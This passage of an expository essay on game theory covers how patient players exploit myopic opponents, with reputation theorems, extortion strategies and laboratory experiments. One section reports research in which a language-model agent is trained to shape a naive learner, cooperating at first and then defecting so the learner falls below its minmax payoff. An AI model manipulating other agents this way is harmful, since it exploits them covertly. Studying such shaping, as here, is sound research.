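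The myopic player gets 0, about the same as the opponent that accepts the worst terms. Its myopia therefore deprives the patient player of 3/2 without benefiting the myopic player. Myopia also rules out steady mutual cooperation, which would give both players 1.

In a duopoly where firms can choose any quantity, the myopic firm does gain from ignoring threats of future punishment. Suppose the patient firm offers to make 5 units if its rival makes 1, and commits to flooding the market with 12 units forever if the rival makes more. Under this arrangement, the patient firm earns 30 and the rival earns 6. The rival could break it to earn 12.25 once and nothing afterward, so a rival with a discount factor of at least 0.51 accepts. A myopic rival would break it immediately, so the patient firm would do better to commit to 6 units, and the myopic rival would earn 9 instead of 6.

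The trimmed two-firm game removes that threat, and a longer horizon can then help the rival. The most the patient firm can do to hurt the rival is make 6 units. With a far-sighted rival, the patient firm does best when it makes 4 units and the rival makes 3, which earns them 20 and 15. A myopic rival never makes just 3 units when the patient firm makes 4, and it may earn 9 instead of 15.

### A rival that is only less patient

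Schmidt's theorem covers an opponent that cares about the future but is less patient than the other player, when the players observe each other's actions exactly. Suppose the game has conflicting interests and the opponent sees some chance, however small, that the patient player is committed to its favorite action. Then, for any fixed discount factor below 1 for the opponent, a patient enough player earns at least close to its commitment payoff in every Nash equilibrium, whatever other types the opponent thinks possible. Pei describes a 1996 extension by Cripps, Schmidt and Thomas to commitments that don't hold the opponent to its minmax payoff, but the extension guarantees the patient player less.

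The proof limits how often the opponent can resist. It can be worked out for the two-firm game with a rival whose discount factor is 0.9 and a patient firm that always makes 6 units and starts with a reputation of 1 percent:

1. The rival could secure at least 9 a round by always making 3. Making 4 against an expected 6 costs it 1, so it resists only if it expects to recover that 1.
2. It can recover the cost only if the patient firm gives way. This is worth at most 7 a round from then on, or 70 in total when it happens.
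3. The discounted chances that the patient firm gives way, now or later, must therefore add up to at least 1/70 each time the rival resists.
4. Each time the patient firm could have given way and didn't, its reputation rises. A reputation that starts at 1 percent can rise only 100-fold, so the chances along the way can't add up to more than the natural logarithm of 100, about 4.6.
5. A chance of giving way in one round can also justify resistance in earlier rounds, with weights of 1, 0.9, 0.81 and so on, which add up to 10. The rival can therefore resist in at most 4.6 × 10 × 70 rounds, or about 3,220.

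| Rival's discount factor | Most rounds of resistance | Patient firm's discount factor needed to be sure of more than 16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.935 |
| 0.5 | 128 | 0.997 |
| 0.9 | about 3,220 | 0.9999 |

These are upper limits, and the rival may resist for much less time. But they show how foresight can protect the rival by making exploitation too slow to be worthwhile for many real firms, though it can't stop an infinitely patient one.

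The theorem concerns only the patient player's payoff. Schmidt credits the game theorist Eric van Damme with observing that a less patient opponent may still do well, because it cares more about the early rounds. Suppose the two firms play (4,4) for 100 rounds and (6,3) from then on. A patient firm with a discount factor of 0.9999 values this at 17.98 a round, close to its commitment payoff. A rival with a discount factor of 0.9 values it at almost 16, because it gives almost no weight to rounds after the hundredth.

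A rival with a longer horizon than the patient firm's could reverse the result. The rival's best commitment is to 4 units, which earns it 16 and holds the patient firm to its minmax payoff, also 16. Schmidt extends the theorem to cases where each player is unsure about the other and finds that reputation favors a player that is sufficiently more patient. In the two-firm game, a sufficiently patient rival could secure nearly 16 if the other firm thought the rival might be committed to 4 units and was itself unlikely to be committed.

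### Why a far-sighted opponent may refuse to best-respond

Outside games of conflicting interests, even a much more patient player can fail to benefit from its reputation. Pei presents Schmidt's counterexample with the following table. The patient player chooses the row, and its payoff is listed first.

| | Left | Center | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 10, 10 | 0, 0 | −7, 9 |
| **Bottom** | 0, 0 | 1, 1 | 1, 0 |

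Both players like the combination of Top and Left best. A myopic opponent would soon learn to answer Top with Left, so a patient player could secure a payoff of almost 10. But suppose the opponent is also patient, and thinks there is an 80 percent chance that the other player is ordinary, a 10 percent chance that the other player always plays Top, and a 10 percent chance that the other player is a "punisher". A punisher plays Top as long as the opponent alternates between Left and Right, but plays Bottom forever once the opponent breaks the pattern.

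In one equilibrium, the patient player always plays Top and the opponent alternates between Left and Right. The patient player averages 1.5 and the opponent 9.5. If the opponent always played Left, it would earn 10 with 90 percent probability, but at most 1 in the other 10 percent of cases, when it faces a punisher. Its average would be at most 9.1. So it plays Right every other round, even though it predicts Top with certainty and would earn 1 more in that round by playing Left.

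A myopic player could never do this, because its choice depends only on the action it predicts for the current round. A far-sighted opponent also needs to know how the patient player would respond if the opponent broke the pattern, as Wolitzky (2024) points out in *Lecture 9*. By playing Top repeatedly, the patient player can convince its opponent that it will keep doing so as long as the opponent sticks to the pattern, but it can't show what it would do after a break, because the opponent never breaks the pattern. Here the opponent's longer horizon lowers its own payoff by only half a point per round, but lowers the patient player's by 8.5.

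Conflicting interests remove the problem because an opponent already at its minmax payoff has no reason to fear a worse one. Noise can also remove it, because accidental actions sometimes break the pattern and let the opponent see what follows. This is why the result of Celentani and colleagues requires imperfect observation. Pei considers this assumption reasonable for competing firms but not for a seller who watches whether a buyer buys.

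Pei also describes a solution that Evans and Thomas proposed in 1997. It requires the opponent to think the patient player might be committed to punishing every failure to best-respond, for one round after the first lapse, two after the second, and so on. A patient player that imitates this type shows its opponent that lapses are punished. The growing punishments eventually deter a patient opponent, but wouldn't deter a myopic one.

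### When both players are equally patient

Reputation is less reliable still when the players are equally patient, even if they want the same thing. *Lecture 5* (Pei, 2023) works through a 1997 result by Cripps and Thomas. In the game, both players earn 1 if the first plays Top and the second plays Left, and 0 otherwise. The second player thinks the first may be committed to Top, but the first still can't rely on repeating Top to get the second to play Left.

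But suppose both have a discount factor of 0.99 and the first player's reputation is 1 percent. In one equilibrium, the second player plays Right for the first 160 rounds as long as it sees Top. The players settle on Top and Left only after that, so each earns an average of about 0.2 instead of 1. In each of those 160 rounds, the first player plays Bottom with a probability between 1 and 5 percent. If the second player plays Left in a round when the first plays Bottom, both get 0 forever, but if it plays Right, they continue toward Top and Left. Playing Left could earn the second player 1 in the current round, but the small risk to its future payoff outweighs this gain.

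The second player cares so much about the future that a small chance of Bottom keeps it playing Right. Because that chance is small, each observation of Top is only weak evidence of commitment, so the first player's reputation grows slowly. The first player gains nothing by ending the wait early, because its equilibrium payoff would be no higher. Pei notes that the result does not hold if the first player might be committed to a strategy that randomizes over all its actions, or if the players can renegotiate a bad equilibrium.

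Reputation does work between equally patient players whose interests strictly conflict. Cripps, Dekel and Pesendorfer (2005), in *Reputation with equal discounting in repeated games with strictly conflicting interests*, study games in which the first player's favorite commitment leaves the second with exactly its minmax payoff and earns the first the highest payoff possible without pushing the second below that level. In their example, a chain-store game, the established firm earns 2 if the competitor stays out, 1 if the firm accommodates entry and 0 if it fights. The competitor earns 0, 1 and −1 respectively.

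The competitor can't expect much later reward for entering now, because the established firm would have to sacrifice profit to provide it. So in the last round before the competitor gives up, entry is justified only if the chance of accommodation in that round is close to one half. Each fight is then strong evidence of commitment, however patient the players are. The result requires that only the established firm's type is in doubt and that types other than ordinary and committed are unlikely.

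The two-firm game doesn't meet this stricter condition. At (4,3), the patient firm earns 20, more than the 18 its commitment brings, and the rival earns 15. The firms can therefore reward a rival for resisting without hurting the patient firm. Pei also presents a theorem that Chan proved in 2000. If both players are equally and sufficiently patient and the first player's initial reputation is small enough, the first player may earn any feasible payoff above its minmax payoff. The exceptions are games with strictly conflicting interests and games in which the committed action is always best for the player taking it and also brings its highest possible payoff. The two-firm game is neither kind, so the patient firm could earn anything from just above 16 to 20.

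An equilibrium close to (16,16) shows what a longer horizon can do for the rival. Let both firms have a discount factor of 0.99, and let the patient firm's reputation for 6 units be 1 percent:

- An uncommitted patient firm makes 4 units in the first round 99 percent of the time, and both firms then continue at about (4,4).
- If the patient firm makes 6 instead, its rival keeps making 4 for the first 40 rounds and only then switches to 3. Waiting for this would earn the patient firm 12 for 40 rounds and 18 afterward, a discounted average of about 16, so it gains nothing by holding out.
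- In each later round of the standoff, there is a chance of about 0.15 percent that the patient firm gives way. If the rival is making 4 at that moment, both firms make 4 from then on, except that the rival makes 3 just often enough that the patient firm doesn't mind when it gives way. If the rival is making 3, the patient firm returns to 6 for good.

If the patient firm gave way, this rival would gain almost 700 in total, so a 0.15 percent chance of that justifies losing 1 in the current round. A myopic rival with the same beliefs would produce 4 against the patient firm's 6 in at most six rounds, so the patient firm could be sure of a payoff of 17.65.

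Patience doesn't guarantee this outcome. In the equilibrium described earlier, the patient firm always makes 6 because a single lenient round would end the pattern. This equilibrium holds whatever the rival's discount factor. The patient firm's rule doesn't depend on what its rival makes, so even a very patient rival gains nothing by resisting and does best to make 3 and earn 9, just as a myopic firm would.

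### Extortion and theory of mind

A player can also be extorted without understanding its opponent at all. William Press and Freeman Dyson (2012), in *Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma contains strategies that dominate any evolutionary opponent*, found rules that let one player fix the relation between the two players' long-run average payoffs. The extortioner needs to remember only the previous round, as in the following rule for the prisoner's dilemma above.

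| Previous round | Extortioner's payoff | Opponent's payoff | Chance that the extortioner cooperates next |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 1 | 1 | 0.8 |
| Only the extortioner cooperated | −1 | 2 | 0.3 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 2 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Both defected | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The extortioner's average payoff is three times the opponent's, whatever the opponent does. After each round, the rule changes the extortioner's chance of cooperating by one tenth of the difference between its own payoff and three times the opponent's. After mutual cooperation, for example, both players earn 1, so the chance changes by one tenth of 1 − 3, falling from 1 to 0.8. A probability can't keep rising or falling forever, so these changes average zero over a long game, and the difference between the extortioner's payoff and three times the opponent's must average zero too.

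Suppose the opponent cooperates in a fraction y of rounds, chosen at random. The extortioner then cooperates in a fraction 5y/7 of all rounds. The opponent's average payoff per round is 3y/7, and the extortioner's is 9y/7. An opponent that adjusts y in small steps and keeps the changes that raise its average payoff will move toward full cooperation, where it gets about 0.43 a round and the extortioner gets about 1.29. It doesn't need to know anything about the extortioner's rule or aims, because it uses only its own payoffs to adjust y.

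Press and Dyson also describe rules that directly fix the opponent's average payoff. If a player cooperates 75 percent of the time after its opponent cooperates and 25 percent of the time after its opponent defects, the opponent averages 0.5 whatever it does. An opponent that adjusts step by step therefore has nothing to learn from its results.

Press and Dyson argue that only an opponent with a theory of mind can do better against extortion. Such an opponent understands that the other player has aims and can change its strategy, so it can see that the extortioner also depends on its cooperation. It can refuse to cooperate, which leaves both with about 0, until the extortioner offers fairer terms. The game then resembles the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other rejects the offer. The extortioner may also hold out. Laboratory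 experiments have since tested how people respond to such pressure.

An opponent also has reason to refuse only if it values later rounds. While it refuses, it loses the 0.43 a round it could get by giving in, and it gains only if the extortioner later agrees to mutual cooperation, which is worth 1 a round. With a discount factor of 0.9, refusing is worthwhile if the extortioner gives way within about eight rounds.

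A myopic best-responder behaves differently from both the adapting player and the one that refuses. It always defects, even if it knows the extortioner's rule exactly, because defecting earns it 1 more in the current round. The extortioner soon stops cooperating, and both players then get 0. The adapting player compares average payoffs over many rounds, so the rewards that follow its cooperation influence it even though it has no model of where they come from.

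The myopic player isn't defecting to get better terms, although its defection may look like a refusal to be extorted. If the extortioner switched to copying its opponent's previous move, a player that had been refusing could return to cooperation and earn 1 a round, while the myopic player would keep defecting and average 0.

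## What happens when people and machines face such opponents?

Someone who gives way to an opponent in an experiment may be myopic, confused or kind. With a computer program there is no such doubt, because the researcher writes its rule. The closest laboratory counterpart of the myopic firm is therefore a program that plays against a person in the role of the patient firm.

### People against a myopic program

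In *Rage Against the Machines*, Dürsch, Kolb and colleagues (2008) had 681 people compete against programs in a larger version of the two-firm game. Each firm could make up to about 110 units. The price was 109 minus total output but never less than zero, and each unit cost 1 to make. In the one-shot equilibrium, each firm makes 36 units and earns 1,296. If one firm commits to 54 units and its rival best-responds by making 27, the first earns 1,458 and the rival earns 729.

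Each game lasted 40 rounds. Most people played online, and many played more than once. They knew their rival was a program with a fixed rule, but not which of five rules it followed.

One of the five programs was a myopic best-responder. It calculated the most profitable quantity on the assumption that its rival would repeat the previous round's quantity, then added a small random error. This assumption is a crude model of an opponent, accurate only when the opponent repeats itself.

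The person who earned the most against this program made 55 units in every round, so the program's forecast was correct from the second round on. Ignoring the random errors, its best reply was 26 or 27 units, which earned it about 702 a round, while the person earned about 1,458. Consistent with the theory, the program was exploited even though it predicted its opponent correctly.

Most people played less consistently. They averaged 52 units against this program's 28 online, and 49 against 29 in the laboratory. About 19 percent of first-time players made at least 50 units in 36 or more of the 40 rounds, as did 32 percent of repeat players. On average, first-time players earned slightly less than the equilibrium profit of 1,296 and repeat players earned more, so only repeat players exploited the program in the strict sense of gaining from its loss.

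People also played less aggressively when their pay depended on their profits. In the laboratory, first-time players paid this way averaged 43 units across all five programs, compared with 48 for those paid a fixed fee. Online players competed only for a place on a list of high scores, so the online results may overstate how often people would choose high quantities in a real market.

### What a crude model costs

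One participant beat the expected result of a steady 55 by repeating a cycle of four quantities. The table leaves out the program's random errors.

| Person makes | Program expects | Program makes | Person earns | Program earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 108 | 42 | 33 | −108 | −33 |
| 70 | 108 | 0 | 2,660 | 0 |
| 54 | 70 | 19 | 1,890 | 665 |
| 42 | 54 | 27 | 1,638 | 1,053 |

The person floods the market once, which drives the program out for the next round, and then profits because the program returns slowly. The person averages 1,520 a round and the program about 421. The participant commented "tried to trick him" after one game and "tricked him" after another.

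In *Dynamic Exploitation of Myopic Best Response*, Schipper (2019) works out the best way to steer such a program. The best cycle averages 1,522, and the participant came within 2 units of that. In games where a higher action by one player always makes the other want to go higher, or always makes it want to go lower, the best plan moves in only one direction over time instead of cycling. The duopoly is an exception because its price cannot fall below zero. If the price could turn negative, flooding the market would cost the person 3,564 instead of 108, and the cycle would no longer be worthwhile.

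A myopic firm that predicted accurately would not fall for this. It would answer the four quantities with 0, 19, 27 and 33 units, and the person's profit would average only about 1,044. A person who knew this would go back to producing a steady 54 units, and the firm would earn 729. That is more than the 421 it earns with the crude model, but less than the 1,296 it would earn in the one-shot equilibrium. Roughly a third of the gap between 421 and 1,296 comes from the crude model, and the rest comes from replying correctly to a committed rival.

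In the small two-firm game, using the crude model costs the program almost no profit. A patient firm that alternated between 6 and 4 units against such a program would earn 12 and 20 in turn, an average of 16. It would earn 18 by always producing 6, so it has no reason to mislead the program.

Steering also requires some knowledge of the opponent. Schipper concedes that his solution is problematic if the manipulator doesn't know how the other player learns. Participants in the duopoly had to infer how the program learned from its replies, and about a quarter of first-time players facing the best-responder varied their quantities much more in the first ten rounds than later.

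### Slower, stubborn and all-knowing programs

Another program used fictitious play, best-responding to the whole record of its opponent's quantities instead of only the last one. People needed more rounds to push its output down, and its profit settled above 1,000 a round, the best result of the five programs. This fits the theory's prediction that a rival that adapts slowly costs more to exploit. The protection might not have lasted beyond 40 rounds, since Schipper argues that a sufficiently patient player can still exploit fictitious play in this game.

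People could exploit every program except the one that imitated whichever firm had earned more in the previous round. Both firms receive the same price, so as long as that price is above cost, the firm that produces more earns more. The program therefore copied high quantities instead of cutting its own output in response. People earned less than half as much against it as against the best-responder, and less than the program itself. But the program avoided exploitation by starting something like a price war, which lowered its own profit too.

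Dürsch and colleagues also simulated an "omniscient, myopic" player, which predicted each program's next quantity exactly, random errors included, and best-responded to it. Repeat players, without this foresight, earned more than the simulated player against three of the five programs, including the best-responder. Two best-responders move toward producing 36 units each and earning the equilibrium profit of 1,296. A person who keeps producing 54 units earns more because the program responds by producing less. The simulated player earned more than the repeat players against fictitious play and especially against the imitator.

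The simulation supports the claim that predicting an opponent is no substitute for influencing it. It doesn't show how much an accurate predictor loses to a patient opponent, because the programs only adapted to past play and did not plan ahead to exploit an opponent.

People may also treat programs more harshly than they treat each other. In this experiment, people playing against programs chose quantities that averaged more than 33 percent above the equilibrium. In an earlier experiment by Huck, Normann and Oechssler, with a similar market but human rivals, the average was about 9 percent below it. Dürsch and colleagues suggest that people are less aggressive toward human rivals because they care about being fair to them, fear retaliation or expect them to be harder to fool.

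### People against extortionate programs

In other experiments, the program is the exploiter. Hilbe, Röhl and Milinski (2014), in *Extortion subdues human players but is finally punished in the prisoner's dilemma*, had 60 biology students play 60 rounds against programs that followed rules of the kind Press and Dyson discovered. The students did not know how long the game would last or that they faced a program.

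Each player gets 3 points for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator 0. Under the harsher of two extortionate rules, the program's average score exceeds 1 by three times as much as the person's does. A person who always cooperates averages about 1.9 points and the program 3.7, while if the person always defects, both average about 1. Two generous rules reward cooperation about as strongly, but under them the program never does better than the person on average.

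The students cooperated in 34 percent of rounds against the extortionate programs and in 68 percent against the generous ones. The extortionate programs earned more than the students they faced, but the generous programs earned over 18 percent more than the extortionate ones. In the last ten rounds, a third of the students facing extortion never cooperated.

A student who held out against the harsher program by cooperating 10 percent less often lost about 1.1 cents a round and cost the program about 2.9 cents. Hilbe and colleagues interpret holding out as costly punishment, and more than half of the students said that a wish for equality had affected their decisions.

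The students were not myopic in the sense of the theory. A myopic player would defect against unfair and generous programs alike, so defection alone would not prove that the students were punishing unfair programs. But students facing generous programs cooperated twice as often as those facing unfair ones. The latter gave up payoff to resist unfair terms, which a myopic firm never does. Their resistance could not succeed, because the programs' rules were fixed, but they had no way of knowing that.

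### Did people yield because they knew resistance was useless?

In *Extortion can outperform generosity in the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2016) told only half of their 256 students that their opponent was a fixed computer program. They tested the harsher extortionate rule and the more generous of the two generous rules, in games of either 60 or 500 rounds. The table shows which rule earned the program more.

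| | 60 rounds | 500 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| **Students knew it was a program** | No significant difference | Extortion |
| **Students did not know** | Generosity | Generosity |

In the long games with informed students, the extortionate program averaged 2.94 points a round and the generous one 2.26. Students facing extortion cooperated in 56 percent of the first 100 rounds and 76 percent of the last 100. Over the last 60 rounds, the extortionate program averaged 3.13, slightly more than it could have earned from constant mutual cooperation. The ratio that its rule enforces implies that the students facing it averaged only about 1.65 over the whole game.

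The students may have yielded because they understood their opponent correctly. Someone who knows that an opponent will never change has no strategic reason to hold out, and cooperating nearly doubles their score. If so, their better understanding would have helped them a little and the extortioner a great deal, just as a correct forecast of 6 units does in the two-firm game.

But the instructions also told uninformed students that they faced a "fixed opponent", although the students may have taken this to mean only that their partner would stay the same. The clear difference between the groups was the word "computer". Wang and colleagues point out that people may demand less fairness from a machine. A student who would reject humiliating terms from a person might accept them from a program without considering whether it could be influenced.

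Time to learn mattered too. The extortionate rule is random, so people need many rounds to discover that cooperation earns more in the long run, and informed students facing it showed no upward trend in 60 rounds. But time alone was not enough, since uninformed students cooperated less with the extortioner over 500 rounds. That makes a pure learning explanation unlikely but leaves two others, that people know resistance is useless or that they don't mind unfairness from a machine. To help separate the two, researchers could tell some people that they face a human who must follow a fixed rule and others that they face a program that adapts.

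These students also differ from the myopic player. Defecting would have earned them more in any single round, so their growing cooperation shows that they responded to rewards in later rounds. The experiment shows that people who care about the future can learn to accept extortion.

### When short-run players see a better record

D'Arcangelo, Andreozzi and Faillo (2021) came closer to the theory's series of short-run players in *Human players manage to extort more than the mutual cooperation payoff*. They gave 112 students fixed roles in a trust game and paired them at random in every round, for at least 20 rounds. Players in one role had their past behavior shown to each new partner, which gave them a reputation to protect. Players in the other role had no visible record, so they had little reason to do anything but respond to their current partner.

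Each side earned 4 when both cooperated. The player with the reputation could earn more by defecting against a cooperating partner. The partner did better by cooperating only if that player's chance of cooperating was above 25 percent. A player known to cooperate half the time could therefore expect a best-responding partner to cooperate, and would average more than 4.

In one version, partners saw how often the player had cooperated in all earlier rounds. In the other, they saw only the player's last action. The students first played directly and then submitted rules for a computer to carry out.

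| | Partners saw the overall frequency | Partners saw only the last action |
|---|---|---|
| **Players who averaged more than 4, direct play** | 34 percent | None |
| **Players who averaged more than 4, submitted rules** | 59 percent | None |

When partners see only the patient player's last action, they can respond to each defection by defecting, and most of them did. When they see how often the player has cooperated overall, they can better estimate the chance of cooperation, but one more defection barely changes the record, so the player can profit by cooperating just often enough.

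The partners who submitted rules behaved much like myopic best-responders. The most common rule was to cooperate with anyone who had cooperated at least half the time, and no partner insisted on full cooperation. The available frequencies rose in steps of 25 percentage points, and cooperating with someone who cooperated 25 percent of the time earned no more than defecting, so this rule gave up no payoff in any round.

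This experiment is the most direct evidence that better information about a long-run player can shift payoffs toward that player. The shift falls short of exploitation as defined for the two-firm game, because partners who cooperate only when cooperating benefits them still earn at least the one-shot equilibrium payoff. The better record both improved the partners' forecasts and changed which behavior was worthwhile for the players they were forecasting.

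Pulcu (2024), in *Individualistic attitudes in Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma undermine evolutionary fitness*, reanalyzed an experiment in which fifty people first spent 180 trials predicting whether each of two programs would accept offers from someone else. They then made 120 offers of their own to each program. The more selfish program still earned more than they did, which Pulcu regards as a failure to escape extortion. The evidence is weak because each program accepted or rejected offers according to a fixed formula, and generous offers may simply have been the best reply to a program that often refused low ones. The experiment also had no comparison group with worse training in prediction.

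### Agents that shape other learners

Machine learning research studies the problem from the patient player's side. In "opponent shaping", one learning agent chooses its actions partly for their effect on what another agent will learn. LOLA (Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness), a 2018 method, updates the agent in a way that accounts for the opponent's next learning step. It requires the opponent's learning rule and accounts for only one step. M-FOS (Model-Free Opponent Shaping), from 2022, removes both limits by treating the opponent's whole course of learning as a longer game and learning by trial and error which strategies work in it.

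*Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* (Garcia Segura, Hailes and Musolesi, 2025) adapted this approach to language models, using two copies of Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. Training updated one copy, the "naive learner", after every 20 rounds to raise its own score, and treated its opponent as a fixed part of the environment. It updated the other copy, the "shaper", only after five such blocks, so the shaper was rewarded for how its play affected the learner's later behavior. The shaper's input also included a running count of past outcomes.

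The table gives average payoffs per round after training. The last column adds the minmax payoff, the floor for an accurate myopic player.

| Game | Two naive learners | Shaper | Naive learner facing the shaper | Minmax payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | 1.00 each | 3.96 | 0.10 | 1 |
| Matching pennies | About 0 each | 0.99 | −0.99 | 0 |
| Chicken | 2.00 each | 2.98 | 1.01 | 1 |

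In the prisoner's dilemma, the shaper at first cooperated often enough to keep the learner cooperating, then gradually shifted to defecting almost all the time. The learner ended up with less than its minmax payoff. An accurate myopic player would have foreseen the defections, defected as well and earned 1. It would also have averaged at least 0 in matching pennies, a version of the coin-guessing game. In both games the shaper exploited the learner's poor model, and accurate prediction would have prevented this.

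Chicken is the only one of the three games in which the learner's loss resembles the myopic firm's. The shaper went straight and the learner swerved, which was its best response. An accurate myopic player facing the same shaper would also have swerved and earned 1. But unlike the patient firm, the shaper needs no patience to keep going straight.

Garcia Segura and colleagues also tested whether the shaper succeeded only because it had more information. They gave one of two naive learners a summary of all the play in the current block but did not change how it was trained. The extra information alone did not produce shaping. This supports the distinction between knowing more about an opponent and having a reason to influence it, although a summary of past play is much less informative than an accurate model.

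A steerable learner can also benefit, depending on the shaper's payoffs. In the stag hunt, two players do best by hunting a stag together, but each can settle for a hare alone. Two naive learners averaged 1.30 each, while a shaper and a naive learner playing together averaged 3.96 each. When the researchers changed the prisoner's dilemma so that mutual cooperation gave the shaper its highest payoff, the naive learner's average rose from 1 to 2.86.

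These results come from one small model that could choose only between two fixed words in each game. Garcia Segura and colleagues leave open whether larger models would be easier or harder to shape, and whether negotiating in ordinary language would change the outcome.

### The missing experiment

None of these studies varies only how accurately a myopic player models a patient opponent. The duopoly experiment compared programs with different rules. The extortion experiments changed what people knew, but those people cared about later rounds. The trust game changed what short-run players could see, but the players with reputations knew about the change and could adapt to it.

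The two-firm game could be used to separate these effects. A program would play the myopic firm and best-respond to a forecast that is right either 60 or 100 percent of the time. In one condition, the patient firm's outputs would come from a recording in which it always makes 4 units, so it could not react. More accurate forecasts should then raise the myopic firm's average profit from 15.6 to 16. In the other condition, a person who is paid by results and knows the forecasts' accuracy would play the patient firm over many rounds. If that person finds the most profitable strategy, more accurate forecasts should lower the myopic firm's profit from 15.6 to 9.

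A language model could take the program's place if it had to state a forecast before each choice. Researchers could then replace some of its forecasts with better or worse ones and check whether it best-responds to the replacements.

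## What could protect a myopic player without making it far-sighted?

The patient firm produces 6 units only because the myopic firm then cuts its own output to 3. Protecting the myopic firm without changing its horizon therefore requires preventing that cut, keeping the patient firm from benefiting from it, or keeping the patient firm from relying on it, and a more accurate forecast does none of these.

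### A rule set in advance

Suppose the myopic firm's manager cares only about the current round, but its owner expects to keep the firm for years. The owner can't make the manager patient, but can order the manager to make 4 units in every round. Even if the manager still predicts the patient firm's output perfectly, the forecast no longer affects what the myopic firm does. The patient firm then makes 4 units too, so the myopic firm earns 16 a round instead of 9, the same as the firm bound by a contract.

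In *An Essay on Bargaining*, Schelling (1956) argues that the power to constrain an opponent may depend on the power to bind oneself. One of his methods is to send an agent who visibly cannot change their instructions. He mentions a Yale rule that instructors could not change a grade once they had recorded it, which protected them from students' threats.

An owner can also change what the manager wants. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) studies owners who pay managers for a mixture of profit and sales revenue. That mixture would change nothing in the two-firm game, where production costs nothing and revenue therefore equals profit. A bonus for each unit produced, which John Vickers analyzed in 1985, can change the manager's choice. If the other firm makes 6 units, making 4 brings the manager a profit of 8 plus four bonuses, while making 3 brings 9 plus three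 bonuses, so any bonus above 1 makes 4 units better than 3. The owner can recover the cost of the bonuses by lowering the manager's fixed pay, as long as other people would take the job on the same terms.

If firms can choose any quantity, the owner can do more than protect the firm. With a bonus of 3 per unit, the manager makes 6 units and a rival that maximizes its current profit makes 3, so the two firms swap roles. But the rival's owner can offer a bonus too. Fershtman and Judd's formula implies that if both owners do, each firm makes 4.8 units and earns 11.52, compared with 16 if neither did. *Strategic delegation in a sequential model with multiple stages* (2011) likewise finds that firms choosing their quantities simultaneously would all prefer that nobody delegated.

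A fixed order to make 4 units avoids this escalation. Fershtman and Judd point out that a rival can't manipulate a manager who has to produce the one-shot equilibrium quantity, so the rival does best to produce that quantity too. The drawback is that the manager can't adjust when demand changes. In a slow month when the price is 10 minus total output, the manager could earn 9 by answering the rival's 4 units with 3, but the order requires 4, which earn 8. For this reason, Fershtman and Judd expect owners who are unsure about demand to avoid such orders.

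The order, like the stubborn firm's ignorance, helps only if the patient firm knows about it. Fershtman and Judd assume that managers know each other's contracts and suggest that repeated play would eventually reveal them.

Even a known order may not last. The patient firm could make 6 units until the order expires, hoping that the owner won't renew it. If the owner doesn't, waiting is profitable over the same periods as against a stubborn rival that eventually catches on, which is up to 40 rounds at a discount factor of 0.99 but only three at 0.9. The order therefore has to last longer against a more patient opponent.

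### A penalty for yielding

A large enough immediate penalty for yielding would make the myopic firm hold out without being ordered to. When the patient firm makes 6 units, the myopic firm loses only 1 by making 4 units instead of 3. If it had to pay a penalty of more than 1 for making 3 against 6, it would make 4, because that would now be the best action for the current round. The patient firm would then prefer to make 4 units too, so the myopic firm would never have to pay the penalty.

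Schelling suggests creating such a penalty with a bet. A buyer who values a house at $20,000 bets a third party $5,000 that they won't pay more than $16,000 for it. Paying $17,000 would now cost the buyer $22,000 in all, so a seller who knows about the bet has to accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

But the third party may agree to cancel the bet. Suppose the patient firm makes 6 units and its myopic rival, bound by a similar bet, makes 4. If released, the rival would make 3 and earn 1 more, and the patient firm would earn 6 more. The two firms could offer the third party up to 7 for the release in that round alone, whereas it collects nothing while the rival keeps to its bet. Schelling proposes betting with many people at once, since negotiating with all of them would be expensive for an opponent. In a related scheme, a firm binds itself by selling a third party the right to royalties that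 would make every output but one unprofitable. Schelling imagines institutions that specialize in buying such rights and depend on a reputation for never renegotiating, which makes them patient players on the myopic firm's side.

An outside party could charge for the service, because the protection is worth up to 7 a round to the myopic firm. *Game Manipulators* (2023) studies binding contracts offered by an outside party, and says that no earlier work had explored how much agents can profit from delegation contracts.

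A penalty that exists only in the player's own feelings is harder to buy off. In an ultimatum game over $10, a responder who cares only about money accepts $1, so the proposer offers $1. If the responder hates unfairness enough to reject anything below $4, a proposer who knows this offers $4. The responder doesn't need to value the future, because rejecting $1 immediately feels better than accepting it.

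The economist Robert Frank argued in *Passions Within Reason* (1988) that emotions such as anger can serve as commitments in this way. The emotion has to be recognizable to other people and hard to fake. Schelling similarly observes that a man who threatens to stab himself on someone's porch unless they give him $10 is more likely to get the money if his eyes are bloodshot.

A refusal also doesn't have to hurt the opponent more than the person refusing, and Slantchev (2014), in *National Security Strategy*, rejects the common claim that a credible threat must. A responder who turns down $3 out of $10 loses less than the $7 it costs the proposer, but one who turns down $6 loses more than the proposer's $4. Either refusal can change the offer if the proposer expects it.

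A weak dislike of yielding can leave the myopic firm worse off than having no such dislike. Suppose the patient firm can build a reputation for randomizing, making 6 units just often enough that the myopic firm prefers to make 3. As the penalty for yielding to 6 rises, the patient firm has to make 6 more often to get that response. The profits below exclude the penalty.

| Penalty for making 3 against 6 | How often the patient firm makes 6 | Myopic firm's profit | Patient firm's profit |
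|---|---|---|---|
| None | Just over 50 percent | About 12 | About 19 |
| 0.5 | Just over 67 percent | About 11 | About 18.7 |
| 0.9 | Just over 91 percent | About 9.5 | About 18.2 |
| More than 1 | Never | 16 | 16 |

Whether a strong dislike of yielding survives in a population depends on whether opponents can see it. In 1992, Werner Güth and Menahem Yaari developed an approach to such questions in which people act on their preferences, but material success determines which preferences spread. When this approach is applied to a series of myopic firms, refusal to yield spreads if the patient firm can recognize the firms that refuse, because they earn 16 and the others earn 9. If the patient firm can't tell them apart, the profits are the same as in the market with both accurate and stubborn firms. While fewer than a third refuse, the refusers earn 1 less than the others, so refusal dies out.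 Once more than a third refuse, everyone earns 16.

A clever opponent may also keep the player from feeling that it has conceded. Schelling describes bargainers who reinterpret an opponent's commitment so that the opponent can concede without seeming to break it. A firm that hates giving in to aggression might accept a rival's output of 6 units if the rival blames the increase on a new factory.

### Noticing deception and threatening to quit

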